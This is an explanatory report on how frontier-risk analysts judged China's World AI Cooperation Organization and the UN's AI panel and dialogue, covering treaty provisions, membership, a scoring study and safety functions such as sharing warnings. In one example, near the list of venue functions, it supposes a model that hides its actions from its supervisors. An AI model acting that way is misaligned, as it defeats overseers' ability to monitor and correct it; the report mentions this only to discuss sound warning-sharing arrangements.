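# How frontier-risk analysts judged the World AI Cooperation Organization and the UN's AI bodies

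## What are the World AI Cooperation Organization and the UN AI bodies, and who has judged them?

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. China proposed it in July 2025 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual meeting in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Between those dates, the United Nations set up two AI bodies with China's support. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) is a group of experts that assesses the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a meeting at which all UN member states discuss how to govern AI. Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI want to know whether governments could use these bodies to prevent a catastrophe, or whether the bodies will mainly spread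 AI's benefits to countries that have so far had few of them.

A well-funded organization could work both to spread AI's benefits and to prevent a catastrophe, but the two aims can conflict. Spreading the benefits means giving more people access to capable models, computing power and know-how, often through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Preventing a catastrophe may mean withholding some of that, because a developer can't recall a model once its weights are public, and users can remove its safeguards. The aims also compete for time. A minister who joined an organization to get training places and data centres has little reason to spend its annual meeting on the failures of systems that a few companies elsewhere build. The worry is dilution, meaning that other aims displace catastrophic risk from a forum's agenda, time or decisions. But a country can't enforce a safety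 rule without engineers who can test AI systems, so training them also contributes to safety.

### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. The usual examples are AI-assisted biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control, when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Giving only well-meaning people access to a system matters a great deal for preventing such attacks, but helps much less against loss of control.

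Capacity building means providing training, computing power, data and technical help so that poorer countries can use and govern AI. In a typical example, President Xi Jinping pledged at WAIC in July 2026 to provide 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*.

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain founded one in 2023 and later replaced "safety" in its name with "security". China's nearest equivalent is a network of institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted at the AI summit in France in February 2025 and presents itself as the counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its official standing was unclear until WAIC that July, when an official of China's main economic planning agency said the institutions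 had founded it "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on the 2025 conference, called this the first public confirmation by an official.

### From a Chinese initiative to a treaty

- October 2023: Xi put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles. Two of them prepared the ground for WAICO, on the reading in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows standards policy in China: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and AI as a global public good under the UN framework.
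- September 2024: The UN General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future. In an annex, the Global Digital Compact, member states committed themselves to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
- July 2025: Premier Li Qiang proposed "a global AI cooperation organization" at WAIC. The conference also released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, a thirteen-point document that includes support for an early start to both UN bodies. Concordia AI noted that the plan came out under the conference's name and not directly from the central government, and that nobody had publicly named an agency to carry it out.
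- 26 August 2025: The General Assembly fixed the terms of reference of the two UN bodies in resolution 79/325.
- 6–7 July 2026: The Global Dialogue met for the first time, in Geneva.
- 16 July 2026: Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in the room, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xi announced the new organization at WAIC the next day.

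The signed agreement enters into force only after three states ratify it, according to an article-by-article account by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. He worried about the consequences of this very low threshold. With three members, the Council, WAICO's decision-making organ, would have a quorum of two. Its members are to seek consensus and, if that fails, decide by two-thirds of those present and voting. Magliveras concluded that a single vote could then carry a decision. Two-thirds of two votes is both of them, so this could happen only if one of the two members present abstained, but the larger concern that WAICO could start work as little more than an arrangement between two governments still holds.

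China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement creating WAICO on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Twelve days later, Kazakov (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, reported that Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had signed a decree accepting the agreement and that the Russian foreign ministry would notify Beijing. That makes two states whose approval has been publicly reported. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the start of the Russian decree. The site most likely confused the two, so its date is poor evidence that WAICO legally exists.

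Countries have joined the organization faster than they have ratified it. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC counted 37 members in August, and Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun put the number at 38 by 9 November. The United States is not a member, though China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited it to join shortly before the November 2026 APEC summit in Shenzhen, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, which cites the South China Morning Post.

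Much less is public about what the organization will do first. According to SESEC, WAICO was still settling its leadership in August. Guo's remarks in November, reported in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), still concerned preparations, and he named no secretary-general or work programme. He said the effort would go to practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. He did not mention catastrophic risk, though a few sentences at a press briefing are thin evidence about an organization's future.

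Delegates from member states have also met in Beijing. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls this meeting WAICO's "first summit", but that label may be unreliable, since the newspaper also lists Iran among the signatories of 16 July. Iran's representatives proposed a department for AI ethics, asked for affordable access to models and computing power, criticized technological sanctions, and urged members to counter the military use of AI. That last request fits badly with the founding agreement, which, as Magliveras pointed out, confines WAICO to civilian AI. The proposals give an early idea of what members may ask for, though one delegation doesn't set the agenda.

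### What a venue for catastrophic risk would have to do

A general promise to "address risks" commits a government to very little, so the five functions below serve as a more specific, provisional standard for useful cooperation against catastrophic risk. None of the analysts discussed later proposed the list in this form, although several argue for items on it.

1. Share warnings. Suppose a developer finds that its model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, or that the model hides its actions from the people supervising it. Other developers may be months from the same discovery. To pass the warning on, governments need a named contact on each side, a common idea of what is serious enough to report, and some confidence that nobody will exploit the report against the sender.

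2. Agree tests. If two countries measure danger in different ways, an all-clear from one means little to the other. Methods do exist. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published a framework with early-warning indicators and red lines for such dangers as cyber offence, biological misuse and self-replication, and a companion report applied it to 18 leading models. An international venue would have to get governments to accept one another's methods and results, which is harder than writing a framework.

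3. Set limits. A limit, or red line, is something that no developer may build or no system may do. Scientists from China and the West, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among them, called for global red lines in the "Shanghai Consensus", a statement from a meeting held just before the 2025 conference. Their signatures bind no company and no state. Only governments can turn such a list into an obligation.

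4. Check compliance. The same scientists asked for red lines that are verifiable, and this is probably the hardest item of the five. Arms inspectors can count missiles. An AI model is a file on a company's servers, its dangerous abilities may show up only under careful testing, and both companies and governments have strong reasons to keep outsiders away from it. Without some form of checking, each side has to take the other's word for it.

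5. Manage crises. When an AI system causes serious harm across a border, officials need to know whom to call, how to tell an accident from an attack, and who can order a shutdown. Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua universities held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination on the sidelines of the 2025 conference. It ran under Chatham House rules, which let participants use what they hear but not say who said it.

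A body can be worth having without performing all five functions. A few willing countries with modest staff can start on warnings and tests. Limits and compliance checks matter most for states whose companies build frontier AI, because a rule that binds only other countries would change little. A large membership can therefore help with capacity building but do almost nothing for limits and compliance checks. The China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange estimated that WAICO's 37 members covered nearly half of the world's territory and population. SESEC, which reported the estimate, added that most of those members had limited technological capabilities.

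### Who has judged these bodies

Frontier-risk analysts are researchers or organizations whose AI policy work centres on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Some work for safety organizations and others for general think tanks. They expect different things of an international body, so merging their verdicts would be a mistake.

Concordia AI is one of the two safety organizations that matter most here. It works in Beijing and follows Chinese AI safety policy closely, in both English and Chinese. Its staff attended Li Qiang's speech at the 2025 conference, where it also ran its own forum, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai Consensus. Taking part in the events it describes gives it access that few foreign analysts have, but may also give it reason to word criticism gently. Its newsletter on the conference is also early evidence, written a year before the founding agreement,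 when WAICO had only three stated goals and a tentative address.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, is much more pessimistic. Its researchers expect that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods, and they want governments to stop that work by international agreement. They therefore care almost entirely about the third and fourth functions and see little value in a forum that has no power to restrict development.

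The think-tank researchers are chiefly Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute in Washington, and his co-authors. They study both Chinese AI policy and frontier risk, and tend to ask what Beijing and Washington might realistically agree on. Carnegie also publishes general work on China's diplomacy, so membership in this group depends on an author's subject rather than employer.

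By comparison, general analysts of China and of technology policy focused on influence and hardly mentioned catastrophic risk. Those whom Reuters interviewed about WAICO, and whom Financial Express cited, saw China as trying to become a rule-maker and to offer developing economies an alternative to American chips, cloud services and models. SESEC likened WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending abroad, and left open whether members would get real pluralism or Chinese-led standards. Magliveras, too, wrote mainly about who will set the world's norms.

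That makes them useful as a control. A specialist in trade or standards could also object that Beijing wants influence over the rules, so a frontier-risk analyst's expertise adds little weight to that objection. It adds more to the objection that WAICO has no channel for urgent warnings, because that concerns the subject these analysts know best.

Officials' statements about WAICO are weak evidence of how it would perform in an emergency. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Guterres called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thought it could become a leading international institution. Both men were guests at the conference, and Tokayev leads a founding member, so their remarks mainly show that WAICO has support.

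## Is the World AI Cooperation Organization built for development or for safety?

The founding documents are better evidence than these endorsements, and they describe an organization built mainly for development. Safe AI is among WAICO's aims, but its planned work consists of training, technology sharing and industrial cooperation. No task in the main summaries of the agreement deals specifically with catastrophic risk. The Council could add safety work later by setting up a working group, and China had already published several proposals that such a group could take up.

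### The three aims of 2025

When Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025, official media announced three goals for it. In Concordia AI's translation, these were to deepen innovation cooperation and "unlock AI dividends", to promote inclusive development and bridge the AI divide, and to strengthen coordinated governance so that AI is beneficial. The AI divide is the gap between countries that can build or afford advanced AI and those that can't. A government could pursue the first two goals without ever testing a model for dangerous abilities. Safety belongs most obviously under the third, but "beneficial" is broad enough to cover coordination on privacy, on fair prices or on keeping models from helping to build a pathogen.

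At that stage, Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Technical guidelines can cover how to test a model for danger. But the ministerial meeting where Ma invited other governments to help design the organization dealt mainly with AI divides. Concordia AI noted that the meeting's agenda still included risk prevention and controllability, but the official summary gave them little emphasis. Yin Hejun, the science minister, told the same meeting that technological monopolies and AI divides were major challenges. Chinese officials seem to have presented WAICO to future members mostly as a way to address unequal access to AI.

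In June 2026 the State Council Information Office, the Chinese government's press office, presented the organization as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide", the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. Xi Jinping also called it an answer to the Global South at the launch a month later, according to Xinhua.

### What the founding agreement provides

Russia's Foreign Ministry has published the text of the agreement, according to Klerk.ru. Magliveras, SESEC, the Chinese Foreign Ministry and a regional communications body have summarized parts of it. Their summaries are consistent with one another, though they may leave out important clauses.

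China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the shortest statement of WAICO's purpose, which is to promote cooperation and global governance and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The 2025 goals did not include the word "safe". However, Concordia AI reported that Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, had used the same three adjectives in July 2025 at a meeting with Geoffrey Hinton and other guests. The word therefore probably came from a stock official phrase, so its appearance is weak evidence that the founders negotiated over safety.

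According to SESEC's fuller account, members are to close the digital and AI divide and let countries develop AI on open, fair and non-discriminatory terms, but also to reduce risks and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy. The promise of non-discrimination could conflict with safety. Suppose some members concluded that only a few vetted laboratories should have a model that can help design pathogens. Keeping it from everyone else would be a form of discrimination, and a government that wanted the model could cite the agreement against those members.

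The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a group of communications authorities from post-Soviet states, lists three objectives for WAICO in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026): wider international cooperation, more access to AI technologies and services, and safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. Tatar-inform, a Russian news agency, gave the same three when Russia's cabinet accepted the agreement in November. RCC separately lists WAICO's main functions, which are harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source development. None of these is itself a safety function, although a technical standard could specify how to test a model.

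SESEC's list of work priorities leans even further towards development:

- Capacity building comes first, through policy exchanges, technological cooperation, training and joint research.
- WAICO is also to serve as a platform that matches supply with demand, so that a country that wants AI for its hospitals or factories can find someone to provide it. The same priority includes building open-source ecosystems together.
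- Members are to support the UN in carrying out the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals.

Any of these could include safety work. Joint research might include safety research, and support for the Global Digital Compact could include help for the UN Scientific Panel. But neither SESEC nor RCC mentions a plan to use them this way.

A Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. The Council may create subsidiary bodies and working groups, so members could start safety work without amending the treaty. If they failed to reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting could still approve a group on model testing proposed by a few interested governments.

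Paying for it may be harder. SESEC, RCC and the Chinese Foreign Ministry don't explain who will fund the organization. Safety testing takes specialists, computing power and secure access to models, so a testing group without a budget could do little more than exchange information. If most of the money comes from China, other governments will have reason to doubt a WAICO test that finds a Chinese model safe.

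According to SESEC, any state may join, and the Council may admit other states and intergovernmental organizations as observers. Open admission suits an organization meant to spread technology much better than one meant to exchange warnings. A government that has learned how a model helps with cyberattacks won't want to tell every member state. A smaller working group might solve that problem, but including companies would be harder because the observer rule, as SESEC describes it, doesn't cover them. Companies would usually be the first to discover a dangerous ability.

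### The Action Plan's safety proposals

China had more detailed safety ideas available when it proposed WAICO. The Action Plan, released at the same conference, opens by describing AI as an "international public good", in the text that Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) carried. That fits the development agenda, but the plan also contains a good deal on safety. Concordia AI picked out these measures:

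- risk assessments, targeted measures to reduce risks, and emergency response
- testing and evaluation systems, with shared platforms so that countries can recognize one another's safety tests
- a global framework for "threat information sharing"
- more research on safety, transparency and interpretability, which is the study of how models work inside
- traceability systems to help prevent misuse
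- a compliance system for open-source AI and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities
- international exchanges on good safety practice

Chinese officials didn't publicly assign any of these measures to WAICO, and none appears in its three announced goals. The plan calls for established standards organizations, such as the International Telecommunication Union and the International Organization for Standardization, to speed up work on safety standards.

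The table sets the plan and the agreement against the five functions of a venue for catastrophic risk.

| Function | Nearest proposal in the Action Plan, from Concordia AI's list | Nearest provision in SESEC's and RCC's summaries of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Share warnings | Framework for threat-information sharing | Policy exchanges |
| Agree tests | Shared platforms for mutually recognized testing | Harmonizing technical standards |
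| Set limits | None | None |
| Check compliance | Open-source compliance system; traceability | None |
| Manage crises | Emergency response | None |

Giving WAICO the whole Action Plan would therefore help with warnings, tests and crises, but would do little to restrain a frontier developer. Concordia AI's list includes no red lines, and a compliance system for open-source AI wouldn't let anyone inspect a closed model on a company's servers.

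Agreeing on common safety tests is the function closest to WAICO's existing work. If members are going to harmonize technical standards anyway, they could include these tests. Doing so would serve their own interests, because a country that imports its AI needs to know whether the product is safe and often can't find out alone. Crisis management fits less well, partly because the agreement confines WAICO to civilian AI. In the first hours of an AI-assisted cyberattack, officials may not know whether a foreign military is behind it, so it would be unclear whether WAICO could act when its members most needed it.

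The treatment of open-source AI may also have changed between 2025 and 2026. The Action Plan paired open-source development with a compliance system and safety guidelines. SESEC and RCC both report that the agreement supports open-source ecosystems, but neither mentions the guidelines. The treaty may still include them. If it doesn't, that is a serious loss for safety, because a developer can do little once a model's weights are public.

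At least one speaker at the launch asked for something closer to a safety body. Guterres called for mutually recognized standards on model testing, risk identification and liability, according to an AI-generated summary published by Caixin Global. The same summary says Hun Manet, the prime minister of Cambodia, a founding member, asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power. Tokayev offered to host a regional office for Central Asia. An AI-generated summary is an unreliable source for anyone's exact position, but the requests from member states fit the development agenda.

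China also works on AI safety. At the 2025 conference, CnAISDA ran a session on development and safety, the event's first main session to focus explicitly on safety. It also released an updated set of voluntary company commitments there. Five more companies had signed, bringing the total to 22, and a new clause committed signatories to take part in global dialogues on AI safety. Beijing seems to have given development and safety to different institutions, with WAICO handling development. A foreign government that wanted to discuss dangerous models with Chinese experts might do better to start with CnAISDA than with WAICO.

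### Who has joined

SESEC's list of the 29 founders, which counts Russia under Asia, is as follows:

- Asia: China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia and Oman
- Africa: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia
- Latin America: Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela
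- Europe: Belarus and Serbia

None of them had formally announced membership before the signing day, as Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* noted. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to China Central Television (2026): Dominica, Georgia, Tanzania and the five already mentioned.

China is the only member whose companies build models near the frontier. The United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, has not joined. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, and France, where Mistral is based, have not joined either, nor have Canada, Japan, South Korea or the other EU countries. Any rules WAICO adopted would therefore not apply to most frontier developers.

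A common standard that Chinese companies had to meet could still prevent some harm, because they release many of the open-weight models that WAICO's members are likely to use. WAICO's members would need help to write one. Of the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which the United States launched in 2024, only Kenya has joined WAICO.

### Comparing WAICO with other AI institutions

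One study tried to put numbers on WAICO's priorities. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen AI governance institutions and documents in a draft from June 2026, a month before the founding. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. They read each body's statement of purpose and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of seven principles. Five of the seven went into an index:

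orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A separate score from 0 to 5 covers formal machinery. A body earns a point for each of five things: a secretariat, a budget, a charter that anyone can read, rules for voting and a defined membership. These are some of the results:

| Institution or document | Orientation | Formal machinery |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1 |
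| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | 0.0 | 3 |
| International network of AI safety institutes | −1.0 | 3 |
| OECD AI principles | −1.0 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 5 |

A body can take safety seriously and still score as high as WAICO's +2.0, because the index measures the balance between two groups of principles. It subtracts the marks for rights and safety from the marks for sovereignty, development and openness, so a body with full marks on all five would score 3 − 2 = +1. With full marks for sovereignty, development and openness, WAICO could have reached +2.0 by getting full marks for safety and none for rights, full marks for rights and none for safety, or half marks for each. It could also have reached +2.0 with a total of 2 on the first three principles and nothing for rights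 or safety. Its mark for safety could therefore be 0, 0.5 or 1.

The other end of the scale has the same problem. A body devoted only to safety would score −1.0, as the network of AI safety institutes does, but the OECD's principles also score −1.0. The EU AI Act could reach −2.0 only with full marks for both rights and safety and none for the rest, so it ranks "further" from WAICO than the safety institutes do largely because of rights.

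Guey and colleagues print the totals in the paper and put the separate marks in an online dataset. The paper gives a hint about safety by listing "safety and controllability" among the Action Plan's six stated principles. But they drew on an official report of Li Qiang's speech for WAICO's own row. They acknowledged that an early declaration tends to be broader than a negotiated legal text, and that they hadn't formally tested whether other coders would reach the same scores.

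The signed agreement allows a rough second scoring. Going by SESEC's summary, sovereignty, development and openness all deserve full marks. Safety deserves half a mark or a full one, depending on how heavily one weighs a clause about mitigating risks. Rights might get nothing, or half a mark for the references to the UN Charter and a human-centred approach. That gives a score between +1.5 and +2.5. Moving safety from a side issue to a central aim would change the total by only half a point.

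The score for formal structure has changed much more. WAICO now has a charter, voting rules, a defined membership and, on paper, a secretariat. It scores 4 out of 5 because it lacks only a budget. A stricter scorer might give it 3, because it was still settling its leadership in August. Either score is at least as high as those of the UN bodies and the network of safety institutes, so a lack of formal structure no longer explains why WAICO has no safety programme.

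Guey and colleagues considered whether WAICO might compete with Western-led bodies, complement the UN or coordinate the Global South, and thought the evidence best fitted a coordinating role. They called it "a caucus with an address", where developing countries could agree a position and take it to larger forums. They also found an obvious reason for these countries to join, since none of the eight Western and like-minded institutions in the sample made development a central aim. A caucus could still affect catastrophic risk, but mainly through what its members asked for in other forums, such as the Global Dialogue.

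The paper ends with three testable predictions, and the early record supports all of them. It predicts that most members will be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies, and most are. It predicts no political condition for joining, and SESEC reports that any state may join. It also predicts little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mostly by advanced economies. Of the 38 countries that had signed WAICO's agreement by November, at least three (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) belong to both.

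These were fairly easy predictions, since Ma had promised open membership in 2025. They also can't show whether WAICO will work on safety, because an organization could fulfill all three whether it ignored catastrophic risk or took it seriously. A harder test would be whether the Council sets up a working group on model testing, gives it a budget and lets it publish a result that a Chinese developer dislikes.

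## How did frontier-risk analysts judge the organization in 2025 and after its founding in 2026?

WAICO has published no work programme, so nobody can apply that test yet. Analysts have had to judge it from announcements, speeches and, since July 2026, its founding agreement. In 2025 Concordia AI thought it was too early to say what WAICO would achieve, while Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest took the proposal as a sign that China puts spreading AI ahead of frontier safety. The founding agreement mostly supports the three analysts' reading. In July 2026 MIRI collected hopeful Chinese statements about AI governance but didn't mention WAICO. In November 2026 a report led by two safety researchers counted WAICO among the forums dealing with frontier risks, but didn't explain what it would contribute.

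### Two judgements of a proposal

Concordia AI was more cautious, writing after the 2025 conference that the organization could become a significant part of China's AI diplomacy but that too few details were public to judge its impact. Officials had called the Shanghai headquarters tentative and given no timeline, so Concordia AI concluded that planning was at an early stage.

This optimism was mainly about diplomacy. WAICO could do a lot for China's relations with developing countries without making an AI catastrophe any less likely. Concordia AI was not generally reluctant to give China credit. In the same issue, it saw strong support for international safety measures in the Action Plan, though the plan had a text to examine and WAICO did not.

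Concordia AI came closer to judging WAICO when it said that the official summary of the ministerial meeting emphasized AI divides more than risk. The meeting brought together more than 30 countries and international organizations, and Concordia AI thought it had mainly concerned cooperation among Global South countries. Those countries' aims were a fair indication of what WAICO would become.

Still, the ministers may have talked about risk more than their official summary suggests. Such summaries can leave things out, as Concordia AI itself pointed out about Geoffrey Hinton's meetings with Chinese officials that summer. It thought he had probably raised risks such as loss of control, but the summaries didn't list the safety risks discussed.

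Elmgren, Singer and Guest argued in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that China's international approach increasingly centres on spreading AI around the world. The commentary draws largely on their earlier research into CnAISDA. They cited Li Qiang's support for WAICO and another initiative, which he announced in New York, to bring AI into the "real economy" of other countries. They concluded that China's AI governance puts development and growth ahead of frontier safety, both at home and abroad.

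The proposal for WAICO was weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. When the analysts wrote, the organization had no charter, and its stated goal on governance could have included safety. A government can also found a development organization because it has already assigned work on safety to another institution, so one body's goals are poor evidence of how the government ranks development and safety overall. A comparison of budgets, staff and the attention of senior officials would be better evidence.

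They had stronger evidence on those points, though it concerned CnAISDA. The association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. After a 2024 Communist Party document called for an "AI safety supervision system", many observers expected China to create an institute that would test frontier models. CnAISDA turned out to be mainly a platform for talking to foreigners. The three authors also reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul had fulfilled them, but called compliance elsewhere patchy too. This evidence would support most of their conclusion even if China had never proposed WAICO.

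The analysts called CnAISDA an authoritative channel for engaging China on frontier safety. They noted that its founding document proposes early-warning thresholds for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. The published summaries of WAICO's founding agreement contain no comparable proposal.

Their inference has held up well so far. A model-testing programme in the agreement would have been strong evidence against it, but none appears in the summaries.

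Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written when CnAISDA was still new, makes almost the opposite prediction. It says the new organization, which it calls WAIO, would replace CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety governance and would resemble the AI safety institutes of Britain, France and the United States. WAIO would also represent China and its allies abroad, including at the UN, while the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, would handle only domestic rules.

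The first part of this hasn't happened. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) gave four accounts of China's AI scene for the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, described China's safety work as the job of a growing network. He named CnAISDA, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, institutes in Beijing, standards bodies and the leading developers, but not WAICO. He mentioned WAICO only as a way to spread AI's benefits to the Global South. It is still unclear whether WAICO will speak for China and its allies at the UN.

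### Safety researchers looked elsewhere in 2026

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo from the month WAICO was founded, lists twelve signs that China is willing to coordinate with other countries on AI. They include Xi's call at WAIC for measures to "forestall loss of control" and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in 2025 about "reckless competition among countries". Seven of the twelve come from governments, and the rest come from Chinese institutions and researchers.

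The memo's text doesn't mention WAICO, even though MIRI quoted from both of the speeches in which Chinese leaders promoted it. It quoted Li Qiang's wish, in July 2025, for a global governance framework "as soon as possible", citing a Reuters article whose headline was about the proposal for a new organization. It also quoted Xi's remarks on loss of control from his speech at the 2026 conference. In the same speech, Xi called WAICO "a major move by China", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. MIRI also quoted a statement from 2023, before China founded WAICO, in which China supported talks at the UN about "an international institution to govern AI".

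MIRI didn't explain why it left out WAICO, so the omission isn't evidence of a judgment about the organization. WAICO was only days or weeks old, and the memo is more about China's willingness to cooperate than about where it might do so. MIRI may also have thought WAICO irrelevant, since training officials and sharing technology do nothing to stop the development of superintelligence. That is a guess, though it would fit MIRI's known views.

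The memo is limited evidence of Chinese willingness. MIRI selected encouraging statements and included no counterevidence, although Xi also used the 2026 speech to urge the world to seize the opportunity of open-source AI. Four of the twelve entries feature one scientist, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who doesn't speak for the government and had already signed open letters in the West about extreme risks from AI. MIRI also dated CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months after its debut in France. The memo does show that senior officials have been ready to talk about such risks in public, but not which institution they would use to reduce them.

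Kristy Loke also left WAICO out of her contribution to the Asia Society collection. Her omission is more significant than a trade specialist's would be because she is a research fellow at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Loke read Xi's speech as a long-term commitment that Chinese companies would keep sharing models, know-how and infrastructure with other countries. On frontier risks, she called for "selective coordination" between Washington and Beijing because, she argued, the two leading AI powers face similar dangers and have the most to lose. WAICO, which does not include the United States, has no role in that proposal.

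Concordia AI also seems to have found the China–US talks more newsworthy than WAICO. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, carried twelve posts between 22 May and 29 October 2026. Four mention the talks in their headline or subtitle, and none mentions WAICO. One of the twelve, published on 28 July, was a special edition on WAIC, with a headline about safety updates "from President Xi to cybersecurity". Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, also told Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, that he had seen more discussion of cybersecurity in China. The headlines don't show whether Concordia AI is still suspending judgement on WAICO, as it did in 2025.

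The founding therefore changed the available evidence more than it changed analysts' stated opinions. Concordia AI had complained that too little about WAICO was public. Enough is now public about WAICO's purposes, membership and voting rules, but still too little about its impact, which Concordia AI had wanted to judge.

### WAICO in a frontier-safety report

The most favourable mention of WAICO by people who specialize in frontier risk is in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026). Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies extreme risks from AI at the University of Cambridge, led the report. All eleven members of the writing group, which includes Zeng but not Ó hÉigeartaigh, work at Chinese institutions, two of them at the conference itself. Dozens of others contributed material or comments, including staff of Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent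 and the European safety organization SaferAI. According to a note at the front, the conclusions are the writing group's own and don't represent the position of any individual, institution or country.

The publisher has an interest in the subject. China's internet regulator runs the World Internet Conference, which meets in Wuzhen, according to Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026). Readers would therefore have reason to discount any praise for China's new organization, but the publication contains very little.

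In their survey of international cooperation, the writers gave WAICO two sentences, recording its founding and repeating its official statement of purpose. The same passage covers the two UN bodies, the international network of AI safety institutes and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety from the first AI summit, in 2023. The writers concluded that such mechanisms are providing "shared platforms" for understanding risks, comparing evaluation methods, aligning standards and building capacity.

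That conclusion fits some items on the list much better than others. The network of institutes has carried out joint tests, and the UN Scientific Panel has published a preliminary report. Nobody has reported comparable work by WAICO, and the writers gave no example of its work on frontier risks. In their recommendations, they named the UN and two annual conferences, their own and WAIC, as places to connect work across countries, but they didn't name WAICO.

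They also pointed to a statement by the chair of WAIC 2026, which called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with international crisis-management mechanisms where necessary. This is much closer to what a venue for catastrophic risk needs than anything in the summaries of WAICO's agreement. As with the Action Plan a year earlier, the most useful safety proposals were issued under the conference's name rather than WAICO's.

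The report is more informative about what a new organization would have to improve. Its writers used public information to assess how well prepared 24 countries were for frontier risks at the end of August 2026. These are some of the results:

| Capability | Countries with relatively stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Taking part in international mechanisms and sharing evaluation methods | 14 |
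| Notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | 5 |

Twice as many countries had stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms as had them for warning one another. That gap would remain if governments joined a new organization without changing how they exchange warnings. Six of the 24 countries have signed WAICO's agreement: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, South Africa and Vietnam. All six belong to the middle- and low-income groups, which were substantially less prepared overall than the high-income group.

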